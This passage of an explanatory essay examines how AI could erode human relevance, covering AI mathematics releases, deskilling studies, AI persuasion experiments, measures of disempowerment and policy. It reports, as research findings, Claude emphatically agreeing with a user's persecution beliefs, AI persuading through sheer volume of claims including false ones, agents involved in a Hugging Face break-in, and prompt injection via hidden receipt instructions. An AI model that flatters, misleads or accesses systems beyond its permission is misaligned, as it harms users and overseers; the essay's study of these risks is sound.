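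Countries that are already democratic have better prospects. The evidence on oil comes mostly from authoritarian countries that stayed authoritarian, so it is much weaker evidence on whether new wealth destroys a working democracy. Masi and Ricciuti (2019) found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had been a stable democracy for decades, with honest officials and a free press, when it found oil. It gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil and has saved more than $300,000 per citizen in a public fund. Norway shows that a democracy can manage a large income that doesn't come from its citizens. But Norwegians still pay taxes, serve in the army and do nearly all the country's work, so it doesn't show that a democracy can survive without needing its citizens.

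Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Oil provides about 75% of Saudi Arabia's state revenue. In 2022, company taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average country in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. If AI pushed that share toward the Saudi figure, governments would be losing one of their main reasons to keep their citizens productive. This warning sign is useful because tax offices already publish the numbers. But it would miss other ways governments could stop depending on citizens, such as by replacing most of their soldiers with AI.

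Governments may also find AI revenue harder to keep than oil revenue. Oil stays where it is, and its owner can leave it in the ground for ten years. An AI company can move some of its computing abroad, and it has to keep spending on new models because competitors will soon overtake the old ones. If competition is strong enough, much of the benefit will go to customers as lower prices, leaving less profit for anyone to live on.

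Most countries have no leading AI company. If their workers lost their jobs to foreign AI, their governments would lose taxes on wages without gaining an equivalent tax on AI profits. They would be more like the oil producers before the 1970s, when the oil money went abroad. On Andersen and Ross's evidence, that might spare them the political effects of the resource curse, because their rulers would have no large new income that let them ignore voters. Their citizens could keep full control of a government that depended on a foreign company for money and for the AI it needed to run its hospitals.

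## Can people still know and judge for themselves?

Citizens who control their government still have to decide what it should do, and to decide well they need a way to find out what is true. AI could reduce their part in this in three ways. People might stop making discoveries, become unable to check the discoveries AI makes, or stop forming their own judgements about what to believe and do.

Discovering facts, checking them and deciding what to do about them are separate abilities, and a person can lose one and keep the others. A patient considering a knee operation has discovered nothing about surgery and couldn't check the trials her surgeon relies on, but she can still ask about the risks and decide that she would rather live with the pain. Most people have always depended on others for discovery and checking, which has worked because somebody could do both. AI might lead to a society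 where nobody can check the advice, or where patients no longer weigh it.

### 722 manuscripts in one release

Human discovery is under the most pressure in mathematics. On August 28, 2026, OpenAI began training a model that it has neither released nor named. By September 21, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems, at a pace that surprised the company's mathematicians. The best-known problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the company claims to have a proof that a three-dimensional flow can develop a singularity in finite time, which roughly means that a flow that starts out smooth can reach a point where some quantity, such as its speed, grows without limit.

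On October 6, OpenAI published 722 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that the company said most results each came from one prompt to one agent.

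One manuscript concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) govern how prime numbers are spread out. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the zeros that matter have a real part of exactly 1/2. Mathematicians have known since the 1890s that none has a real part of 1 or more, but nobody had ruled out a strip of any fixed width below 1. The manuscript's claimed result is that none has a real part above 7/8, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* quotes the mathematician Alex Kontorovich, who wrote that for a human this would be "an instant Fields Medal", the most famous prize in mathematics.

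If most of these results hold up, AI is superhuman at proving many kinds of theorem. OpenAI's staff still chose what to ask and what to publish. When the company released ten earlier results in August, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credited the arguments to the model, while the staff took responsibility for the proofs being correct. But they can only take that responsibility seriously if they have some way to check the proofs.

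### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

OpenAI published many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean file contains a formal statement, the definitions it uses, and a proof broken into steps. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms or from something already proved. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how convincing it sounds. If the kernel accepts the file, people can know that the statement follows from the axioms without reading the proof, unless the kernel itself is faulty.

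The guarantee covers only the statement as written. Suppose a model produces a checked proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square. The proof is valid because there are no such primes, and so no exceptions, but the theorem is worthless. Real cases are harder to spot, since a condition buried in a long definition might exclude every interesting example. Lean also defines any number divided by zero as zero, so a carelessly written statement can be true for a reason its author never intended.

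Somebody therefore has to compare the formal statement and its definitions with the question that mathematicians were asking. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), the company noze's commentary on the August release, adds that somebody also has to judge whether that is the question that matters. This is much less work than reading the proofs, so Lean lets people supervise far more mathematics than they could read. The ten August results filled 249 pages, and at that length 372 results would fill more than 9,000.

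However, they can't use Lean to find out whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a collection named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" on the site meant only that he personally knew of no solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in papers he had missed, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts. The announcement would have been wrong even if every solution had passed a check in Lean.

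Many of the October results don't have even this guarantee. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that 300 results were formalised. On October 7 OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. Three withdrawals out of 722 would be an excellent record if it lasted, but one day is too short to find mistakes that take an expert months to spot.

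### Correct but unreadable

Much of the criticism since then has been about understanding. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes how a senior colleague of the writer found one of his favourite problems among those solved. He tried to read the paper and said it would have gone "straight into the bin" if he had received it as a journal editor. The writer also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models, about a high-profile result and got the reply that it was "a serious hallucination". Asking a third model wouldn't settle this disagreement between two OpenAI models, so somebody has to produce a formal proof or find a person who can follow the argument.

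More than two dozen Fields medallists had already signed an open letter, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, warning that the AI industry's rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on Navier–Stokes himself, said the October release had wiped out the research programmes of many people early in their careers. He also expects researchers to talk less openly about unfinished work. He has a personal grievance, since he and a colleague allege that OpenAI used their ideas, which the company denies.

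The advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted was calmer. It described the release as the start of a process, because people need time to understand the results and fit them into what they already know, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026). The group had asked AI companies to disclose the model, the prompts and the computing used for each result, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI gave estimates of the computing but did not disclose the prompts or the model's name.

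It isn't obvious that understanding matters so much if the theorems are true. It matters to mathematicians, because a proof they understand often gives them a method for other problems. But if they all refused to read the manuscripts, the checked theorems would still follow from the axioms, and an AI could use them to prove more. Tom's Hardware mentions fears that mathematically capable AI could undermine cryptography, and a method for breaking a cipher works whether or not any person understands it. A mathematicians' strike would keep the rest of the world from learning what AI had found, but it wouldn't stop AI from finding it. So mathematicians are quickly losing their epistemic relevance as discoverers, though they still have it as interpreters.

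The interpreters also have to be trained, and most of them learned to judge hard proofs by trying to write some. If students expect AI to make the discoveries and choose other careers, there may be few people left in thirty years who can tell what a formal statement means.

### Chess and Go after the machines won

Chess players have lived with superhuman AI longer than anyone. IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A year later he helped launch a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer, and for some years a person with a program was stronger than a program alone. In 2005, two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament against teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov attributed their success to how well they worked with their programs.

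The advantage seen in that tournament didn't last, though people who expect human judgement to stay valuable often cite the event. Programs improved until players who overruled them usually chose a worse move. The advantage was clearly gone by the late 2010s, though no single match marks its end. In top correspondence chess, where players may use programs and take days over a move, nearly every game is now a draw.

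Human players got better, at least in Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) studied what happened next, using more than 5.8 million moves made by professionals since 1950. They used a superhuman Go program to estimate the chance of winning after each human move and after the move the program would have played, and counted a smaller gap between the two as a better human decision.

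The quality of professional Go players' decisions had changed little for decades, then rose sharply after AlphaGo. Players also made more moves that nobody had recorded in that situation before, and these new moves became associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues suggest that AI freed players from traditional strategies. Some of the improvement may come from memorizing computer moves that are new to human games. But the study is good evidence that people don't necessarily stop thinking when a machine can think better. Lee, however, retired in 2019 and said one reason was that AI could not be defeated.

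Both games survived because audiences wanted to watch people, and organisers could ban computers during play. The ban does almost no harm, because nobody outside the game is worse off when a human champion misses the best move.

A hospital can't copy this solution, because banning an AI that finds cancers doctors miss would lead to more deaths. Go players also learn under conditions that few professions share. Their rules are exact, every game soon ends in an undisputed result, and they can replay a lost position against the program as often as they like. A ministry that reforms pensions can't run the reform again and may wait twenty years to see the effects, and even then people will disagree about whether it went well. Unlike a chess player, who knows for certain that the program is better than she is, an official may never find out whether the AI's advice was better than her own.

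### Doctors with and without the detector

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) tested whether doctors keep their skill at colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, once AI shares the work. They studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI detector that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and looked only at examinations done without it. In the three months before the detector arrived, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of 648.

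A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found no other study with direct evidence of such a decline. It warns that the comparison wasn't randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the difference.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI to help detect growths, then with it, and then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

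| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seven inexperienced doctors** | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| **Six experienced doctors** | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences such as patients' ages, the only clear change was that inexperienced doctors found more while the detector was on. Once it was gone, they were not clearly better or worse than at the start. This is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase, and for the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland.

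The two studies may also have measured different things. The Polish doctors worked without the detector during a period when they routinely used it, and doctors who are used to having suspicious spots marked may look less carefully without the marks. The Norwegian doctors knew they no longer had the detector. If that explains the difference, doctors keep the skill but look less carefully once they are used to the detector, and the danger is greatest when it misses something while everyone assumes it is working.

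### Conversations that users approve of

Losing a skill doesn't always matter. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They were more worried about conversations with AI that lead people to believe false things, make value judgements that aren't really theirs, or act against their own values. Two of them were at Anthropic during the research, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

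The study covered 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, AI rated the conversations and summarised the patterns. A severe risk of distorting someone's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of them, or about one in 1,300. In typical cases, a user suspected that people were persecuting him and Claude emphatically agreed. Some conversations also contained signs of actual harm. In 0.048% the user seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% the user had acted against their own values. Some of these users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

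The risk depended heavily on the subject. The AI found at least moderate risk in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of conversations about software.

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, and found that users approved of those with a moderate or severe risk more often than average. Approval was well below average when people had acted against their values, since many of them regretted it, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. A company that trained its AI only to win approval would learn very little from such users about the harm it was doing.

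These figures suggest that very few conversations do severe harm, though the method would miss a lot. The researchers analyzed each conversation separately, so they couldn't know whether someone acted on bad advice the next day. They would also miss a person who asks AI what to think about a hundred small matters, none of them alarming. In the rated conversations, the risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers couldn't tell whether Claude, its users, or the kind of user who leaves a rating had changed.

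Their measure also differs from relevance. The power plant's former engineer could see her situation accurately and act on her own values every day, and still have no effect on anything outside her home.

### Winning arguments by volume

People have always formed their opinions partly by listening to others argue, and AI has become very good at arguing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In most of them, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI trying to change their minds, and rated the proposal again. The researchers didn't tell them which they were talking to.

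The strongest human opponents were 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They helped choose the topics, were paid to research them and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral subject did, and AI beat them by another 4.6 points. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average.

Go players had improved by studying the program that beat them, so the researchers gave 43 of the debaters eight hours to learn from the AI in a similar way. They could practise against it, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and read what the AI would have written in their place. They gained one point, which may have been due to chance.

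The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. It answered almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. It normally made about 37 factual claims in a conversation, but only 12 under these limits. The number of claims predicted how much people changed their minds better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims had almost no connection with whether listeners thought their partner had made things up.

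The effect extended to small sums of money. In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI raised it by about 21 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, about ten months after the conversation for most of them, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was too small to detect. Participants were also paid, and few people would otherwise spend a quarter of an hour arguing with a stranger about policy. One conversation with a persuasive AI is therefore a small threat to anyone's judgement. Nobody has yet measured what happens to people who talk to one every day. That group would include anyone with the kind of AI representative that Kulveit thinks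 is not enough.

### An accurate answer that nobody can judge

People can lose the ability to judge for themselves without any security breach. Suppose the minister in charge of benefits asks an AI whether to merge two payments, and it sends her a 300-page analysis. The analysis is confidential, a digital signature shows that nobody has altered it, and it arrived on time, so it meets every standard of information security. It may also be right. But if neither the minister nor her staff can follow it, she can only accept or reject it without understanding it. If she accepts the AI's advice every time, the decision no longer depends on her.

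Neither better security nor knowing that AI wrote the analysis would help her. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

A Lean proof shows that an argument is valid, whereas a signature shows only where it came from. But Lean works only for questions that people can state exactly, which excludes whether a claimant is fit for work or whether merging two payments would be fair. Mathematics is therefore close to the best case for checking superhuman AI, and success there doesn't mean that a ministry could do the same.

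People already take advice they can't judge from experts such as surgeons and airline pilots. They are usually right to, because other surgeons and pilots can judge it and some of them have reasons to speak up. A good record can also justify trust. People can tell within a month whether to trust an AI's forecasts of the next day's rain, but it might take several decades to tell whether its advice on pensions is good. By then, the officials who could have done the work without it would have retired.

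### When AI makes people better judges

The minister could also ask the AI to explain itself in a one-page summary, question every assumption in it, and have another company's AI look for mistakes. A patient who used to nod politely at a scan report can now ask what each word means, as often as she likes and without feeling foolish. On this view, AI advice gives ordinary people some of the benefit of having an expert with unlimited time for them, which only the rich and well connected used to have.

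There is evidence that AI can improve people's knowledge and judgment. The Norwegian detector helped doctors who were still learning, and Go professionals made better decisions after AlphaGo. Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study in which conversations with AI taught people as much about politics as searching the internet did, and another in which they lastingly reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Much human campaigning is selective or misleading, so AI doesn't have to be perfect to leave voters better informed than they are now. In the persuasion experiments, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders.

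Others were much less accurate, and a 2026 study that Hackenburg and colleagues also cite found that AI can talk people into conspiracy theories too. Listeners can't be relied on to notice errors, so whether they end up wiser depends heavily on who builds and instructs the AI. This weakens the counter-case but doesn't refute it. People who learn from an honest AI do understand more, but they may have no good way to tell that it is honest.

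Wider understanding also protects some kinds of relevance better than others. A patient who understands her scan still isn't needed to make the diagnosis. But only she can say how much pain she would accept to avoid an operation, and she can judge that better if she knows what the operation involves. Voters face a similar choice between lower taxes and shorter hospital queues. AI could help them see what they would give up with each choice, and their answer would still matter as long as somebody had to act on it.

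People are poor judges of how well informed they are. In the persuasion experiments, participants' sense of having learned a lot was linked as strongly to false claims as to true ones. Users' reports that AI helped them understand something are therefore weak evidence that it did. Stronger evidence would be that people who had discussed a question with AI became better at spotting a deliberate mistake in the next answer.

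## What each concern asks of research and policy

Suppose a tax authority hands its assessments to AI agents. The agents read each return, compare it with records from banks and employers, decide what the taxpayer owes and send the bill. Of the four hundred officers who used to do this work, sixty remain to hear appeals and approve unusually large bills. The authority hires one team to look for ways to attack the new system and another to find out whether people still affect what it does.

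### Two reviews of one system

The security team first lists every key an agent holds, when each key expires and which records a thief could open with it. It then checks privileges, because an agent that only needs to read bank records shouldn't be able to change them. Next, the team picks an old bill and tries to work out from the logs why an agent raised it. Finally, it shuts everything down and times how long the authority takes to recover from a backup.

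The relevance team first asks who can change the agents' instructions. If a minister can rewrite them overnight without telling Parliament or the officers, she can change how the law applies to millions of people before anyone objects. In his interview with Wiblin, David Duvenaud pointed to one possible safeguard, treating the principles loaded into an AI as seriously as a national constitution.

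The team then has the officers work through fifty returns without AI, to see whether they can still do the work. Last, it asks them to refuse a batch of bills. If the bills still go out after 48 hours, the officers' refusal has no effect.

The automated authority could easily pass the security review and fail the relevance review, while an old-fashioned office with four hundred officers and passwords on sticky notes would fail the security review and probably pass the relevance review.

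The sixty remaining officers matter mostly because they would let the authority take the work back sooner. Suppose training takes two years and each trained officer can teach four others at a time. Sixty officers would become 300 after two years and 1,500 after four, so the authority could restore its old staff of 400 within four years. With five officers, it would need six years. With none, it would have to find teachers elsewhere, and other tax authorities may have dismissed their trained officers too.

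### Security has familiar tools

Most of the security agenda extends what organisations already do. Access control limits what each person and agent can reach. Protecting the model's weights matters to the tax authority even if a contractor owns them, because a fraudster with a stolen copy could privately test thousands of invented returns on it and submit only the kind that passed.

Testing means paying people to attack the system before real attackers do, for example by hiding instructions in an uploaded receipt. Incident reporting lets other agencies that use the same agents fix the same vulnerability. Liability gives the contractor a financial reason to do both and to take more care over the keys, because it would have to pay if its agents leaked tax records.

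Chin explains why these tools suit cyberattacks. He classes cyber offence as intentional, the work of a single agent, and linear, meaning that the path from cause to harm is fairly direct. Developers can act upstream by making a model worse at hacking, and defenders can act downstream by strengthening the target. The break-in at Hugging Face doesn't fit this description well, since many agents took part and no person intended it, but its victims could still trace what had happened.

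Chin classes gradual loss of control as unintentional, non-linear and spread over many agents. It is also hard to prevent upstream, because the danger comes from AI being good at many kinds of work, which is what buyers want. For example, a contractor can't make its agents less able to replace tax officers without making them worse at tax work. Chin therefore expects most of the work to happen downstream, in how societies adopt AI and support people who lose their income.

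Liability is a poor remedy for lost relevance. If the sixty officers' loss of leverage harms anyone, it harms taxpayers in general, and no individual taxpayer could prove in court how much worse off she was.

### Four groups of measures, starting with measurement

Kulveit and colleagues sort their proposals into four groups: measuring human and AI influence, preventing AI from gaining too much influence, strengthening human influence, and aligning whole systems of people and AI. The other three groups depend partly on measurement, since a government can't respond to a warning sign that nobody has defined.

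Statisticians could track human relevance through many measures, including the labour share, the money AI systems spend without supervision, the share of popular films and articles that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. The last measure assumes that people can't control laws they can't read. Each is a doubtful guide by itself. The labour share doesn't measure who makes decisions, and the tax code was too complex for most taxpayers to read long before AI.

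*Tracking AI Influence*, an informal website, collects such figures. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that most measures of AI use don't separate uses that give people power from uses that take it away. If all programmers have AI write all their code, they may have lost control of their work, or they may be getting far more of what they want. The post suggests interviewing the people involved as well as counting uses.

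It also lists rubber-stamping as a sign of disempowerment. The tax authority could test for it by planting 100 wrong bills among those sent to officers for approval. If the officers catch only eight, their approval is mostly a formality. A commenter on the post warns that such tests miss institutional failures, such as managers who ignore a correctly identified problem because admitting it might make them liable. So the authority should also check whether anyone cancelled the eight bills that the officers caught.

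### Who can decide without whom

RAND, a US research organisation, published the most usable proposal in April 2026. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) note that no widely accepted measure of human agency exists and borrow one from social choice theory, the mathematics of collective decisions. A group is a decisive coalition if its members can settle an outcome whatever everyone else wants. It is minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

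The authority's appeals panel can show how this works. Three officers, A, B and C, decide by majority.

| Panel | Minimal decisive coalitions | What the officers can do without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Three officers** | A+B, A+C, B+C | Decide everything |
| **Two officers, one AI** | A+B, A+AI, B+AI | Decide whenever they agree |
| **One officer, two AIs** | A+AI 1, A+AI 2, AI 1+AI 2 | Nothing |

Every minimal coalition has two members throughout, so the officers' loss of control is visible in who is in the coalitions, not in their size. If both AIs run on the same model and always agree, the last officer's vote never changes the outcome.

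Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways humans can lose relevance. People may leave decision-making roles, AI may gain such roles, or AI may shape which options reach the people who decide. The last is the easiest to miss. If AI agents settle most disputes before an appeal and choose which ones go forward, a panel of three officers can have full power over the cases it hears but hear only the few that the agents select.

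In the model, the process ends when a single minimal coalition decides everything. That coalition could consist of AIs or of a president and two friends, so an analyst has to check who belongs to it to tell rule by AI from concentration of power among a few people, though the difference might be small for most citizens.

The method works best for bodies with written voting rules. Decisive coalitions are much harder to list in a labour market or a culture. Even on the appeals panel, an officer who always copies the AI appears in the coalitions, so the planted bills would reveal copying that can't be seen in the rule book.

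### Attempts at an index

Nobody seems to have published a working index of gradual disempowerment. In August 2025 Duvenaud told Wiblin that Deger Turan, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* and runs the forecasting platform Metaculus, was trying to build one with others. In July 2026 Metaculus listed three indexes, on the spread of AI, on readiness for AGI by 2030, and on threats to US democracy. The first and last cover subjects related to disempowerment, but a country could adopt AI everywhere without its people losing control, and people could lose influence even if elections stayed fair.

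Duvenaud himself explained that an index is difficult to build because it has to define what it means for a group to want something, and then estimate what would have happened if the group had wanted something else. Suppose a tax cut passes and most voters favoured it. To know whether they had any influence, one would have to know whether the tax cut would have passed if they had opposed it.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes measuring differences in power among those who shape AI. It cites established indexes as encouraging precedents, including the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, which competition authorities use to measure market concentration. That index adds up the squares of companies' percentage market shares, so a single supplier scores 10,000 and four equal ones score 2,500. A tax authority that bought its AI agents from four companies instead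 of one would be harder for any supplier to control, but its officers would be just as dispensable as before.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) has a precise formula, but for one person with an AI adviser. In simplified notation, the index at time *t* is

Dₜ = V(alone) − E[Vₜ]

where V(alone) is how well the person could have done with no adviser, and E[Vₜ] is how well they can expect to do at time *t*, after their dealings with the adviser. The formula judges both by the goals the person had at the start. A good adviser lowers the index, possibly below zero.

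A taxpayer whose AI finds her every legal deduction would therefore count as empowered. But the paper also shows that, under certain assumptions, the more influence the adviser has, the less the person can secure by ignoring it. The paper leaves out changes in what the person wants, which may matter most, and individual scores can't be added up to get a score for a society. For example, a thousand taxpayers might each benefit from their advisers and still have lost the ability to organise a tax strike.

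Definitions also determine what counts as a loss. Sharma and colleagues, who looked for disempowerment in conversations with Claude, don't count lost skill unless it stops people from seeing the world accurately or acting on their values. By that standard, it doesn't count as a loss if an officer forgets how to assess a return while accurate agents do it for her. The relevance team would disagree, because it cares whether she could take over again. Sienicki and Sienicki cover both concerns by separating how much influence people have now from how likely they are to lose it for good. The authority with sixty officers would score badly on current influence but fairly well on the risk of permanent loss.

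Duvenaud is also working on forecasting. He and several others want to train a language model only on text from before 1930, ask it about newspaper headlines from 1940, and see which ways of asking produce good predictions. They would then use those methods on a model trained on text up to 2025 to predict 2035. This is a clever way to test forecasting methods without waiting ten years. But nothing in the 1930s resembled AI that could replace nearly everyone, so methods that work for that decade could still fail to predict the effects of such AI.

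### Limits, delegates and whole systems

To limit AI's influence, Kulveit and colleagues suggest rules requiring human oversight, progressive taxes on AI revenue and cultural norms that support human agency. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) works out one such tax, charged on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. It urges governments to pass the tax early, because states that live on AI revenue will have less reason to care about citizens. (It exaggerates the parallel with oil when it claims that most people in states such as Oman live in abject poverty.)

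But the tax would itself make the state depend on AI revenue, so passing it early helps only if the law also commits the money to citizens and that commitment is hard for a later government to repeal.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, wants governments to accept deliberate inefficiency. Some decisions would require human deliberation even if AI would decide better, because people lose the ability to deliberate if they never use it. Agencies that work on long-term problems would get constitutionally protected budgets, so that new crises couldn't take their money and staff. Sahoo would also limit the flow of capital between sectors and restrict companies' political speech, which in the United States would face serious constitutional objections.

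In his simulation, human capacity falls below the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years without countermeasures, and in 25 to 35 years with the usual ones, such as ways to contest AI decisions. He had to choose the values in the equations that produce these figures, so they aren't forecasts. His general point about crises is more convincing. A tax authority that suffers a data breach will find money for security that week, and the training budget is an obvious source.

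To strengthen people's influence, Kulveit and colleagues recommend better democratic processes, AI that people can understand, and AI delegates for individuals. In the tax example, delegates meant to strengthen taxpayers could take away one of the last things officers decide. Few people contest a bill now, because it takes an evening and some courage. If a delegate did it free of charge, millions might, and sixty officers couldn't hear all the appeals. The authority would then have AI hear them. Taxpayers might still be better off, but the authority should decide in advance which appeals a person must hear.

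Aligning whole systems is the least developed of the four. Even if the authority's agents, the banks' agents and the taxpayers' delegates all do exactly what their users want, they could settle into a pattern that none of the users would choose, such as rules so intricate that only agents can follow them. Kulveit and colleagues call for research into "ecosystem alignment" to deal with such cases, but nobody yet knows what would count as passing a test for it.

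### What current rules cover

Companies that build the most capable AI publish frameworks listing the dangers they test for, and these generally assess what a model can do. According to Chin, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has found agreement on three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; advanced cyber threats; and advanced autonomous behaviour. Moon and Boudreaux observe that existing evaluations don't assess how AI changes human decision-making. Anthropic's figure for how much of its research Claude leads is a partial exception, but it covers only Anthropic's staff, not the staff of its customers.

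The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI names four systemic risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The last two are closest to lost relevance, because people who can't stop an AI have lost influence over it, and manipulation can weaken people's judgement. Neither would cover the tax authority's agents, which would manipulate nobody and which the minister could switch off at any time. The code also wouldn't bind the authority, because it applies to companies that provide models.

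The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is broader, discussing effects on employment and human autonomy as well as cyberattacks. However, it is a review of evidence and sets no requirements.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The accord has four layers: controls inside the company, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the controls should cover areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems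 in unintended ways".

That last phrase closely describes the Hugging Face break-in. The companies didn't agree on a common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so two of them could pass very different audits. None of the four layers deals with people's role in the organisations that use the models.

On the same day, Trump signed an order to give Americans access to government services through an AI chatbot on America.gov, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The chatbot may well be better than searching through dozens of websites. A security audit could check whether it leaks people's data, but nothing in the accord would prompt anyone to check how many officials could still answer the questions themselves. The new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, could address this in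 its report on AI's risks and opportunities, due within 120 days of the force's creation on October 4.

California's 2026 law against firing workers on the decision of AI alone is the only one of these rules aimed directly at a human role. That role is deciding on dismissals, so a manager may still decide to dismiss the tax officers because AI can do their work. The law's protection also depends on how carefully the manager must review an AI's recommendation before agreeing with it.

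| | Cyber capability | Loss of a human role | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developers' frameworks** | Yes | Rarely, and mainly inside the developer | Company policy |
| **EU code of practice** | Yes | Only through loss of control and manipulation | Voluntary code |
| ***International AI Safety Report 2026*** | Yes | Yes, for jobs and autonomy | Review of evidence |
| **White House accord** | Yes | No | Voluntary |
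| **California's law** | No | Yes, in decisions to fire | Binding on employers |

The gap is understandable, because a developer can test before release whether a model hacks, but not whether a tax authority will keep its officers. Rules about human roles therefore have to bind the organisations that use AI. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that governments consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. A minimum number of people would be easy to enforce, but organisations could easily meet it with people who approve decisions without scrutiny, so it would also need something like the planted bills.

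### Where the two agendas conflict

Both agendas would improve the tax authority, but they sometimes conflict, most of all over who gets access to the best models. For security, it is better to give models that are very good at hacking only to a few vetted users. But keeping people relevant is a reason to spread power, which would mean giving taxpayers AI as good as the authority's. Duvenaud expects governments to keep the most capable models for themselves and to deny citizens AI that could organise an effective protest.

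A partial solution is to restrict particular abilities instead of whole models. A taxpayer's delegate needs to understand tax law as well as the tax authority's agents do, but it doesn't need to know how to break into the authority's systems. This works for tax but less well for a protest movement, because the same abilities help people organise against both bad governments and good ones.

Guarding a model's weights causes a similar problem. A government that keeps them in a few well-protected buildings makes theft harder, but it also decides who gets to use the model. Publishing the weights instead gives everyone, including criminals, permanent access to the model.

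The two teams also conflict, less obviously, over the power to stop the system. The relevance team wants officers to be able to halt a cruel or unlawful batch of bills. The security team worries that if one officer can halt every bill in the country, someone could do the same by stealing her password or blackmailing her. Requiring any three of the sixty officers to act together would address most of both concerns. One angry officer or one stolen password couldn't stop tax collection, but three officers who objected to a batch could still halt it.

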